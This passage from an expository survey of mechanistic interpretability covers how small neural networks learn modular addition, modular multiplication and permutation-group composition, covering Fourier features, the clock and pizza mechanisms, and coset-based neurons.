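Four more networks trained from other random seeds had three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies varied between seeds. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. However, networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, had embeddings that were not sparse in the Fourier basis.

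The frequencies also helped explain grokking. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in checkpoints from earlier in training, the loss began to fall before the full network's test loss did. The Fourier mechanism was therefore already forming while the network still failed on new pairs.

### Every table is a sum of waves

The most serious objection to a Fourier explanation is a mathematical fact. For an odd p, any function f on the numbers 0 to p − 1 has an exact expansion

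f(x) = c + Σ [A_k cos(2πkx/p) + B_k sin(2πkx/p)], with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

A Fourier expansion has p coefficients, just enough to match any p values, so both a trained embedding and a table of random numbers have one. The existence of the expansion is therefore no evidence that a network computes with waves. Nanda and colleagues found that a few frequencies suffice and that removing them destroys performance.

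A network can be accurate without relying on a few frequencies. Suppose it worked as a lookup table that gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0. Its scores would contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, so any five would explain 5/56 of the variance, or about 9%, compared with 95% in the trained network. Removing one frequency would shrink the right answer's lead by less than 4%. The lookup table and the Fourier algorithm are therefore competing explanations of the network, rather than the same explanation written in different bases.

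Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measure the share of variance in a network's hidden activations that comes from functions of the sum a + b. They call this share the Fourier fraction, but they point out that the same functions can be built from waves or from indicators, each of which is 1 when a + b equals a particular c and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the same either way, so it does not distinguish between the two. In their networks, it rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy on new pairs went from zero to above 90%. This shows that the features came to depend more on the sum, but it does not show whether they use only a few waves.

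### Is the algorithm natural?

Readers debated online whether the result should have been surprising. One side argued that the one-hot inputs make waves the obvious choice. A one-hot vector represents a number by the position of its 1, not by a magnitude, so adding b is a cyclic shift, which moves the 1 by b places and wraps around at the end.

Shifting the complex wave e^(2πikx/p) by any amount multiplies it by a constant. The Fourier basis therefore diagonalises every cyclic shift, and it is essentially the only basis that does. In the smallest case, p = 2, a shift swaps the two coordinates, which leaves u = (1, 1)/√2 unchanged and multiplies v = (1, −1)/√2 by −1.

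An opponent replied that this argument would also apply to ordinary addition without wraparound, which is a shift of one-hot vectors too. Yet a network would plausibly learn ordinary addition by representing each number by its size and adding the sizes. The evidence for this was weak, since the main example came from an architecture that forces the network to add its two embeddings. The other side pointed out that ordinary addition is the same as addition modulo some number larger than any sum in the data. If so, it is unclear why the two tasks should lead to different representations.

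Another critic noted that the argument from shifts appeared months after the algorithm, and said that predicting the algorithm in advance would have been more impressive. Defenders answered that one researcher had roughly predicted it when asked how a transformer might solve the task, and that teachers already explain modular arithmetic with clocks.

The choice of input affects the result. A one-hot vector contains every frequency at equal strength, so it favours none. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) instead encodes each number as a shifted copy of a chosen pattern. One pattern consisted of three cosine waves of different strengths, so the researchers' choice of pattern determined which frequencies the network could use.

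The argument from shifts explains why waves are convenient, but the task also permits other solutions. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, constructed a network that gets every sum right with weights that are not sparse in the Fourier basis. Finding waves in a particular network therefore shows which solution it learned.

### Multiplication and the order of the numbers

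Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform across the 113 numbers, not across the embedding's 128 dimensions, so rotating the residual stream doesn't change the total strength of each frequency. But the transform also depends on the order of the numbers, which the analyst chooses.

Researchers who studied multiplication modulo p reported that the trained networks used every frequency, which suggested a more complicated algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that they had analysed the networks in the wrong basis.

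The right basis comes from rewriting multiplication as addition. For p = 7, we can produce every nonzero number by taking powers of 3, which makes 3 a generator:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo 6, because the powers of 3 repeat every six steps. The logarithm of 2 is 2 and the logarithm of 4 is 4. These sum to 0 modulo 6, so the product is 3⁰, which is 1. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

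A weight that is +1 for numbers with an even logarithm and −1 for the others alternates in the order of the table, so it is a single wave. In the usual order from 1 to 6, its values are +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1. If we also give the number 0 a weight of 0, the ordinary Fourier transform spreads the variance equally over all three frequencies, so the weight is as dense as possible in this basis, even though it is as sparse as possible in the Fourier basis for the table's order.

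Nguyen found this contrast in a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, with the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues' model. The additive basis uses the usual order of the numbers, and the multiplicative basis orders them by discrete logarithm.

| Measurement | Additive basis | Multiplicative basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum (0 means evenly spread) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
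| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Both spectra describe the same weights, so each can be converted into the other. The earlier researchers were right that the additive spectrum is dense, but they mistook this density for a sign of a complicated algorithm.

There are so many ways to order 112 numbers that an analyst who searched through enough of them might, by chance, find one that makes a spectrum look sparse. Nguyen's order avoids this problem because it comes from the task. The analyst chooses only the generator, and 48 numbers would work for p = 113. Switching between them only renames the frequencies, so the Gini coefficient stays the same.

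The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than it is for addition. Nguyen reports spectra and activation patterns but no ablations, so we know that the embedding is sparse in the multiplicative basis, but not that removing the four key frequencies would ruin the network's performance. Sparse spectra also appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113. Across random seeds at p = 113, about 80% of networks showed the mechanism, and the rest remain unexplained.

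### Predicting the basis before training

A basis is more convincing if a researcher can derive it without looking at the trained network. Morwani and colleagues did this for addition by looking for the networks with the largest margin. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score, on the input where this gap is smallest. Large weights can inflate the gap, so they considered only networks whose weights have a fixed total size. With very weak regularisation, the best solutions approach the largest margin possible at that size.

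They studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares its input. For such a neuron, let û(k), v̂(k) and ŵ(k) be the Fourier coefficients of its weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. The neuron's contribution to the right answer's average lead over the wrong ones is proportional to

Σ û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k), summed over all frequencies except zero.

The limit on size applies to the sum of the squared coefficients, while each term in the lead multiplies three of them, so a neuron gets a larger lead by concentrating on one frequency. Splitting the same sum of squares equally between two frequencies divides the lead by √2, a loss of about 29%. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a maximum-margin network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each neuron has a single frequency and the network as a whole uses every frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks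 and Transformers* (2024) extended the result to sums of more than two numbers.

The theorem correctly predicts waves, but not the number of frequencies Nanda and colleagues found. Their transformers used between three and five out of 56. That result does not contradict the theorem, which covers a different architecture and an unusual measure of weight size. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network with ReLU neurons and ordinary regularisation, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power at one frequency instead of all of it.

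Margin theory describes the best solution but not how training reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training itself. It proves that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the one with the best combination of initial strength and alignment between its input and output waves comes to dominate. This would explain why the key frequencies vary with the random seed. In the main experiment, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, each of the 11 frequencies dominated at least one neuron. But He and colleagues wrote the weights in the Fourier basis from the start, so their theory assumes that the competition is between frequencies and explains which one dominates.

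In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption by starting from the training data. For each value x of the first number, they tabulated the probability of every combination of second number and answer, and called this table a probability signature. For addition modulo 3 with x = 1, the second numbers 0, 1 and 2 lead to the answers 1, 2 and 0, so the table is a constant multiple of the matrix for a cyclic shift by one place. They showed that these signatures determine the largest terms of the gradient when the weights are small.

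The shifts then determine the basis. Suppose shifting a vector q by one place only multiplies it by a factor ω, so that q(y + 1) = ω q(y). Shifting p times returns q to itself, so ω^p must be 1. The vectors that satisfy this are exactly the Fourier waves, and every larger shift also only multiplies them by a factor.

In this basis, the training equations separate by frequency. The first input coefficient of a neuron, for example, changes approximately according to

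dû(k)/dt = C ŵ(k) v̂(k)* − λ û(k)

where C is a constant, λ is the strength of weight decay and the star means the complex conjugate. The other two coefficients follow the same pattern. Each one grows with the product of the other two, so a frequency that starts out strong pulls ahead, while weight decay stops those that start too weak.

Wang and colleagues tested these simplified equations on 50 neurons with p = 7. About half developed a dominant frequency. Of these, 93% had the same dominant frequency as in a real network with the same starting weights.

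Wang and colleagues then applied the method to XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 XOR 3 is 110, or 6. The signatures for XOR flip binary digits instead of shifting positions, and the vectors they share form the Hadamard basis, whose entries are all +1 or −1 apart from scaling. For the numbers 0 to 3, these vectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). When they trained a network on XOR with the numbers 0 to 63, neurons concentrated on single Hadamard vectors appeared and grew, as predicted.

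This was a real prediction, though not a very risky one, because mathematicians already treat the Hadamard basis as the Fourier basis for XOR. The same calculation gives the multiplicative basis for Nguyen's task, since multiplying by x shifts every logarithm by the same amount.

The derivation of the Fourier basis fails for ordinary addition, which favours those in the dispute who thought wraparound was essential. Without wraparound, a shift moves some numbers past the end of the list and never brings them back, so the resulting tables do not have a full set of shared vectors. Calling the task "addition modulo a large number" does not help if the training data contain no sums that wrap around, because the signatures come from those data.

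In all these cases, the basis comes from the task. The task does not determine which frequencies a network uses, how many it needs or whether it uses waves, so findings about these describe the network.

### A neuron that does not settle on a frequency

The predictions also have exceptions. It was an open problem whether a single ReLU neuron that is active at the start, and is trained on the full addition table without weight decay, must end up with a single frequency. In August 2026, Memana proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that, for every prime p ≥ 5, it need not. The question doesn't arise for p = 3, where there is only one nonzero frequency.

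In the counterexample, the neuron starts out active only for 0 + 0, and its output weights push against the correct answer, 0. Training therefore reduces its activation to zero, which leaves it inactive on every input. It then has no gradient, so its weights stop changing. The weights for each number end up with one value for 0 and another for everything else. Apart from the average of these weights, each frequency accounts for an equal share of the energy, 2/(p − 1). For p = 7, that is one third for each of the three frequencies.

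Starting weights near the chosen ones also fail to produce a single frequency, so random initialisation has a nonzero probability of this outcome. An appendix drafted with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol adds a neuron that stays active but memorises only the answer to 0 + 0. This neuron's energy also ends up spread equally over all frequencies. The proofs rely on activation functions that are exactly zero over some range and do not cover common training methods such as Adam.

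Memana's result shows that training on modular addition does not always give a neuron a single frequency. It is consistent with the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, which requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and a single neuron could not learn the whole addition table. In a wide network, neurons that fail to settle on one frequency may do little harm. Wang and colleagues found that weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero, while the few that grew were strongly concentrated on one frequency. A neuron that is inactive on every input adds nothing to the scores, and weight decay would gradually shrink its weights towards zero.

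## Do networks that add on a circle use one mechanism or two?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that two networks trained on modular addition can represent numbers with the same waves but combine the waves differently. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and studied those that place the 59 numbers around a circle for each frequency the network uses. Some of these networks seemed to add angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, while others seemed to average points. Zhong and colleagues called the first procedure the clock and the second the pizza. Two later papers argue that the networks share one mechanism.

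### Adding angles or averaging points

For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the clock procedure adds the angles 270° and 150° to get 420°, the position of 2. The pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face, which lies in the direction of 210° at half the circle's radius. Doubling 210° also gives 420°.

For any a and b, the midpoint is

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

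The vector on the right points along half the summed angle. The factor in front of it shrinks the midpoint towards the centre as the two numbers move apart, and it is still there after the network has doubled the angle. The two procedures therefore produce different scores:

clock: score(c) = cos(w_k(a + b − c))

pizza: score(c) = |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

For example, 8 + 6, 9 + 5 and 10 + 4 all give 2 on the clock face. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 0.87, 0.5 and 0. The last score is 0 because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. 11 and 5 have the same midpoint, although their sum is 4. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but the right answer still gets a low score when the pair is nearly opposite, and the network needs its other frequencies to add those pairs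 correctly.

The procedures also need different operations. The clock multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on another position. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Absolute values can approximately double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

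Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how trained neurons do the doubling. A neuron whose input wave is shifted by an angle φ has an output wave shifted by 2φ. If the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

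In the network they studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. Later, He and colleagues showed that training produces this pattern because the gradient keeps changing both shifts until the output shift is twice the input shift.

### Two measures for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to compare a transformer that has ordinary attention with one that has constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight.

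Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of a has the same effect on a score as the same change to the embedding of b. Zhong and colleagues computed the gradient of the score with respect to each embedding and averaged the cosine similarity of the two gradients over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The pizza's scores depend only on the sum of the embeddings, so the similarity is 1. For an exact clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

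Distance irrelevance concerns the right answer's score:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

In a pizza with one frequency, the right answer's score depends only on a − b, so the result is 0. Zhong and colleagues regard values up to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and higher values as typical of clocks.

| Measurement | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
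|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

Distance irrelevance is better at identifying pizzas than clocks. An exact clock gives every right answer the same score, so both standard deviations are zero and the ratio is undefined. The value of 0.85 therefore comes from the network's departures from the clock formula, and shows only that they depend little on a − b.

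Zhong and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by removing all but one circle from the embeddings. The constant-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero for particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The clock and the pizza are therefore competing explanations, not two descriptions of the same mechanism. After this change, the pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

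The division between clocks and pizzas is not tidy. When Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions, networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch. But after several attempts, they found a very wide network with ordinary attention that both measures classed as a pizza. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had embeddings circular enough for the comparison. The embeddings of the rest included lines and three-dimensional curves, and nobody had shown that networks with these shapes were either clocks or pizzas.

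### One algorithm at a coarser level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder after division by 12. For 9 + 5, the first two remainders are both 2. The numbers from 0 to 11 with remainder 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Each list is a coset, a shifted copy of the multiples of 3 or 4.

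A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors between 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers on which a wave has similar values. For example, moving ten places around the 59 numbers takes a wave of frequency 6 through 60/59 of a turn, so the wave has almost the same value at 0, 10, 20 and 49. A neuron that follows this wave narrows the answer to such a set, and neurons with other frequencies rule out the remaining wrong answers.

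McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network adds up m cosine waves with random frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough for n = 59, and seven are enough for a modulus ten times larger. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both kinds of attention and for plain MLPs.

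A further test used n = 66, which is composite and therefore has exact cosets. Networks of every architecture favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets. Neither the clock formula nor the pizza formula gives a reason to expect this, so the result supports the new account. The support is limited because networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside several that fit no exact coset.

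McCracken and colleagues still treat the clock and the pizza as different ways of carrying out one abstract template, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. The template is very permissive, since a network fits it if its neurons follow waves of a few frequencies and their combined scores single out one answer. Both original procedures already met those conditions. So they are the same algorithm at this level of description, but Zhong and colleagues were asking about a more detailed level.

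### The shape of a group of neurons

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the networks match at the finer level too. They start from a "simple neuron", whose input before the nonlinearity is

N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R)

Here f is the neuron's frequency, and φ_L and φ_R are its shifts for the two numbers. The theorem describes the shape that all first-layer neurons with the same frequency form together.

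Suppose that both shifts are equal in every neuron. Writing θ_a for 2πfa/n and φ for the shared shift, we get

N(a, b) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

Every neuron in the group then mixes the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings. Over all inputs, these coordinates fill a disc, so the group has the shape that the pizza mechanism predicts.

If the two shifts are independent, the group needs the four quantities cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. Each number has its own circle, and the two independent circles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines projects the torus onto the disc.

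The theorem leaves out the clock because of how it defines a simple neuron. A simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, but the clock needs waves in a + b. This restriction matters little for most of these networks, because with constant attention, or none, the input to a first-layer neuron is always a part that depends on a plus a part that depends on b. Only ordinary attention could produce a clock this early, so the case for a single mechanism depends on what happens in the networks that use it.

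Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore reanalysed two models that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each supposed type. They computed the principal components of one group of neurons from each model. In both models, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance. In an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added, each of the first four components explained about 25%, as expected for a torus.

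A clock could also produce two components, because a circle lies in a plane. But an exact clock sends all pairs with the same sum to the same point, so the 3,481 possible pairs would occupy only 59 points on a ring. In both released models, the pairs filled a disc instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained hundreds of new networks and used a method that detects holes in a cloud of points. The points in the first layer mostly formed discs with either kind of attention, and rings appeared only later in the network. This is good evidence that attention in the supposed clock does not finish adding the angles before the MLP begins.

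### What the shared disc leaves open

The analysis of shapes depends on Fourier analysis. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues arranged each neuron's values in a table, with a row for each a and a column for each b, used a Fourier transform to find the strongest frequency, and grouped the neurons by that frequency. The disc appears only after this sorting. In a layer that uses five frequencies, the neurons taken together would spread over about ten dimensions rather than form a disc. The result is therefore not separate evidence that the networks compute with waves. It can still help decide between the clock and the pizza, because both procedures use the same waves.

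The comparison also depends on the layer. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues summarize their work in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* by saying that both architectures contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and in the scores. With ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also combine their simple form with a wave in a + b. The remaining 1% of the variance could matter more than its size suggests, because variance measures how far activations spread, not their effect on the answer.

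Differences also still appear in the original measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed them and found that neither could reliably classify every individual network. As groups, however, the two attention types remained far apart in gradient symmetricity, with a distance of 0.77 on a scale where 0 means that two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.03 for the inputs to which their neurons respond most strongly. The 0.77 is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the two types are "very close to each other under all metrics."

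Two networks can have the same disc and different gradients. The disc describes activations on the 3,481 real inputs, while a gradient describes how a score would respond if an embedding moved slightly off its learned position. Such a move can also change the attention weights in a network with ordinary attention, but not in one with constant attention. So the networks share a mechanism if we mean the form in which the first layer receives the two numbers, but probably not if we include how the network would respond to altered embeddings. As with Sun and Toneva's sorting networks, we have to choose a level of detail before we can count mechanisms.

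### When both formulas fit

Whether the clock or pizza formula better fits a network's scores can depend on which part of the scores is analyzed. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to a constant-attention network, which should use the pizza mechanism. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its scores, and the pizza formula explained 86%. They then split each ReLU into a linear part and an absolute-value part, using ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and kept only the absolute-value part's contribution to the scores. For that contribution, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula explained 85%.

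The discrepancy comes from a weaker second wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which raises the right answer's score when the inputs are nearly opposite and the pizza term is weakest. Suppose the added term has a weight of 0.4. The right answer then scores 0.6 for equal inputs and 0.4 for opposite ones, instead of 1 and 0. The network carries out the pizza procedure and then corrects most of the error that would identify it. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these second waves, but their test with a single circle removed them, which helps explain why the pizza formula fitted so well in that test.

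Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (*Grokking Can Be Steered*, 2026) measured how much the two formulas overlap. They needed to check that the algorithm stayed the same while they studied how the training method affects the number of neurons a network uses. The clock's terms explained 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and the pizza's terms explained the same share in artificial clock scores. This number follows from the formulas. The factor |cos x| averages 2/π over a full turn and its square averages ½, so the shared fraction is (2/π)² / ½ = 8/π², or about 0.81. A fit of 80% therefore doesn't favor either explanation.

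Sager and colleagues distinguished the clock from the pizza in two ways. After fitting the clock's terms, they measured how much the pizza's terms improved the fit. The improvement was 0.19 for artificial pizza scores but at most 0.0012 for their trained networks, about the same as for random noise. They also computed distance irrelevance, which was above 0.97 in every network. Together, these results rule out the pizza's pattern of scores in those networks.

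These results do not show that the networks add angles in the way Zhong and colleagues had described. With the standard training method, the clock's terms explained only 57% of the variance in the scores, although they were enough to classify every held-out pair correctly. The networks also had no attention layers that could have multiplied the waves. They were MLPs that received the two numbers side by side, so no neuron in the first layer could have a wave in a + b before the nonlinearity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in the first layer of a similar architecture.

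*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, extends the name "clock" to three language models that represent numbers along a helix. Tegmark also co-wrote the original clock and pizza study, but this paper came out before the two that merge the mechanisms, so it does not address them.

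## Why did researchers explain the same permutation network in different ways?

Zhong and colleagues compared networks with different kinds of attention, so there was some reason to expect two mechanisms. A dispute that began in 2023 concerns small networks that combine permutations. Three groups of researchers trained the same architecture on the same task, so there was no similar reason to expect different mechanisms, yet they arrived at three explanations. One uses matrices, another uses sets of permutations, and the latest describes a structure that gives rise to both patterns.

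### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation rearranges objects, such as five cards in numbered places. We combine two permutations by applying one after the other, and write ab for applying b first and then a. The order matters. If we start with the cards A, B, C, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B, C, A, while the opposite order gives C, A, B.

Five cards have 120 permutations, which form a group called S5. In a group, combining two members always gives another member, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member a has an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it. Addition modulo p is the simplest example. In the permutation task, a network receives a and b and scores each of the 120 possible answers c.

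A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The 24 permutations that don't move the card in place 5 form a subgroup, because combining any two of them still doesn't move that card. The other 96 permutations fall into four sets of 24, according to where they send that card. These four sets and the subgroup itself are the subgroup's five cosets. Sorting permutations by which card they bring to place 5 also gives five cosets. Another subgroup contains the 60 even permutations, which consist of an even number of swaps. Its two cosets are the even and the odd permutations.

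A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). For three cards, we can number the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation of the corners is then a rotation or reflection of the plane, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. This representation is irreducible because no line through the triangle's center stays in place under all six matrices. For five cards, the corresponding shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions, and its 4 × 4 matrices form the "standard representation". The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations.

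The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the standard representation, it equals the number of cards that the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The identity therefore has trace 4, a single swap has trace 2, and a permutation that moves every card has trace −1.

### A network that multiplies matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each answer c by a trace:

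score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

The trace is largest for the identity, and abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle w_k·a, and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The formula that Nanda and colleagues found is therefore a special case.

The network has separate embeddings for a and b, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and a linear readout. Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence from a network trained on S5:

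- **Scores.** The scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the trace of the standard representation, 0.51 with that of the sign representation, and zero with the rest. These two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using them in place of the real scores lowered the test loss by 70%.
- **Embeddings.** The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17. Sixteen correspond to the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices, and the other is the sign.
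- **Neurons.** The standard representation accounted for 119 of the neurons and the sign for seven, while two were never active. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix ρ(ab) from the activations almost exactly, although it made up only 11% of the variance in the standard neurons.
- **Ablations.** Removing the standard ρ(ab) from the activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, compared with about 4.79 for guessing evenly. Removing the parts that depend on a alone or b alone did no harm.

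This is good evidence that the network uses the standard and sign representations, but weaker evidence that it multiplies matrices. Suppose that the scores are traces of the standard representation, however the network produces them. We can then get the matrix back by adding up the scores with suitable weights:

ρ(ab) = (1/30) Σ score(c) ρ(c), summed over all 120 permutations c.

The scores are weighted sums of the neurons' activations, so one can recover ρ(ab) from the hidden layer of any network with such scores. Recovering it does not show how the ReLU neurons computed it.

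### Neurons that sort permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same setup for S5 and for the 720 permutations of six objects, but they examined individual neurons before the ReLU. At that stage, a neuron's value is the sum of L, which depends on a, and R, which depends on b. In almost every neuron, L and R each took only a few values, and the permutations that shared a value formed a coset.

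To check this systematically, Stander and colleagues searched the 156 subgroups of S5 for the best fit to each neuron. They added up the variance within each coset and divided the sum by the neuron's total variance, so a ratio of 0 means the neuron is constant on every coset. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on permutations of six objects. More than 99.2% of the neurons had a ratio below 1, and the vast majority of these were below 10⁻⁶.

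The simplest neurons detect whether the product is odd. In one example, L is 1 if a is even and −1 if it is odd, and R has the opposite signs:

| a | b | L + R | After ReLU | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −2 | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |

If this neuron is active, the product must be odd. If it is inactive, the product could be odd or even, because the ReLU maps both 0 and −2 to 0. A partner neuron with all signs reversed is active in the −2 case.

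Other neurons use five cosets for each input. Let s be the place from which a takes the card that it puts in place 1, and let t be the place to which b sends the card from place 5. Since b acts first, the product moves the card from place 5 to place 1 exactly when s = t. One such neuron has these values:

| Place (s or t) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, depending on s | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
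| R, depending on t | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum L + R is 2(t − s). After the ReLU, the neuron is active in the ten combinations where t is larger than s and inactive in the other 15. As with the sign, a partner neuron resolves the ambiguity, because the two together give 2|t − s|, which is zero only when s = t. Whenever either neuron is active, the readout lowers the scores of all answers that move the card from place 5 to place 1, relative to the other answers. Together, the neurons for all 25 combinations of starting place and destination rule out every answer but one.

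Stander and colleagues then removed the neurons that did not fit. Removing those with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two. When they lowered the limit to 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still had perfect accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply in many other networks.

They also changed the networks in several ways, expecting each change to damage or spare a coset mechanism in a particular way. The results are averages over the 128 networks.

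| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the signs of both L and R | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse the sign of R only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

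All of this fits the coset account. L and R depend on different cosets, so swapping them should ruin the answers. The answers depend on whether L + R is zero, which stays the same if both signs change but not if only one does. An absolute value lets one neuron do what otherwise takes two. Noise that pushes values upwards should do more damage, because it activates neurons that ought to stay at zero.

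### Does the earlier evidence fit cosets too?

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication is equally consistent with the network using cosets. If a neuron's weights depend only on where a permutation sends one card, those weights can contain only the standard representation and a constant. Such neurons would therefore seem to specialise in the standard representation even if the network never used that representation's matrices.

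The same is true of the scores. A network could score an answer c by counting how many of the 25 cosets contain both ab and c. This count is the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, which equals the standard trace plus one. So we cannot tell from a high correlation with the trace whether a network multiplies matrices or counts cosets.

Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication except for the sign, where it is just multiplication of 1s and −1s. They also pointed to results that the matrix account had not predicted, such as the cosets and the benefit of the absolute value. The readout weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were of the same type but fixed different cards, even though these neurons often shared a representation, so naming a neuron's representation leaves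 out much of what the neuron does.

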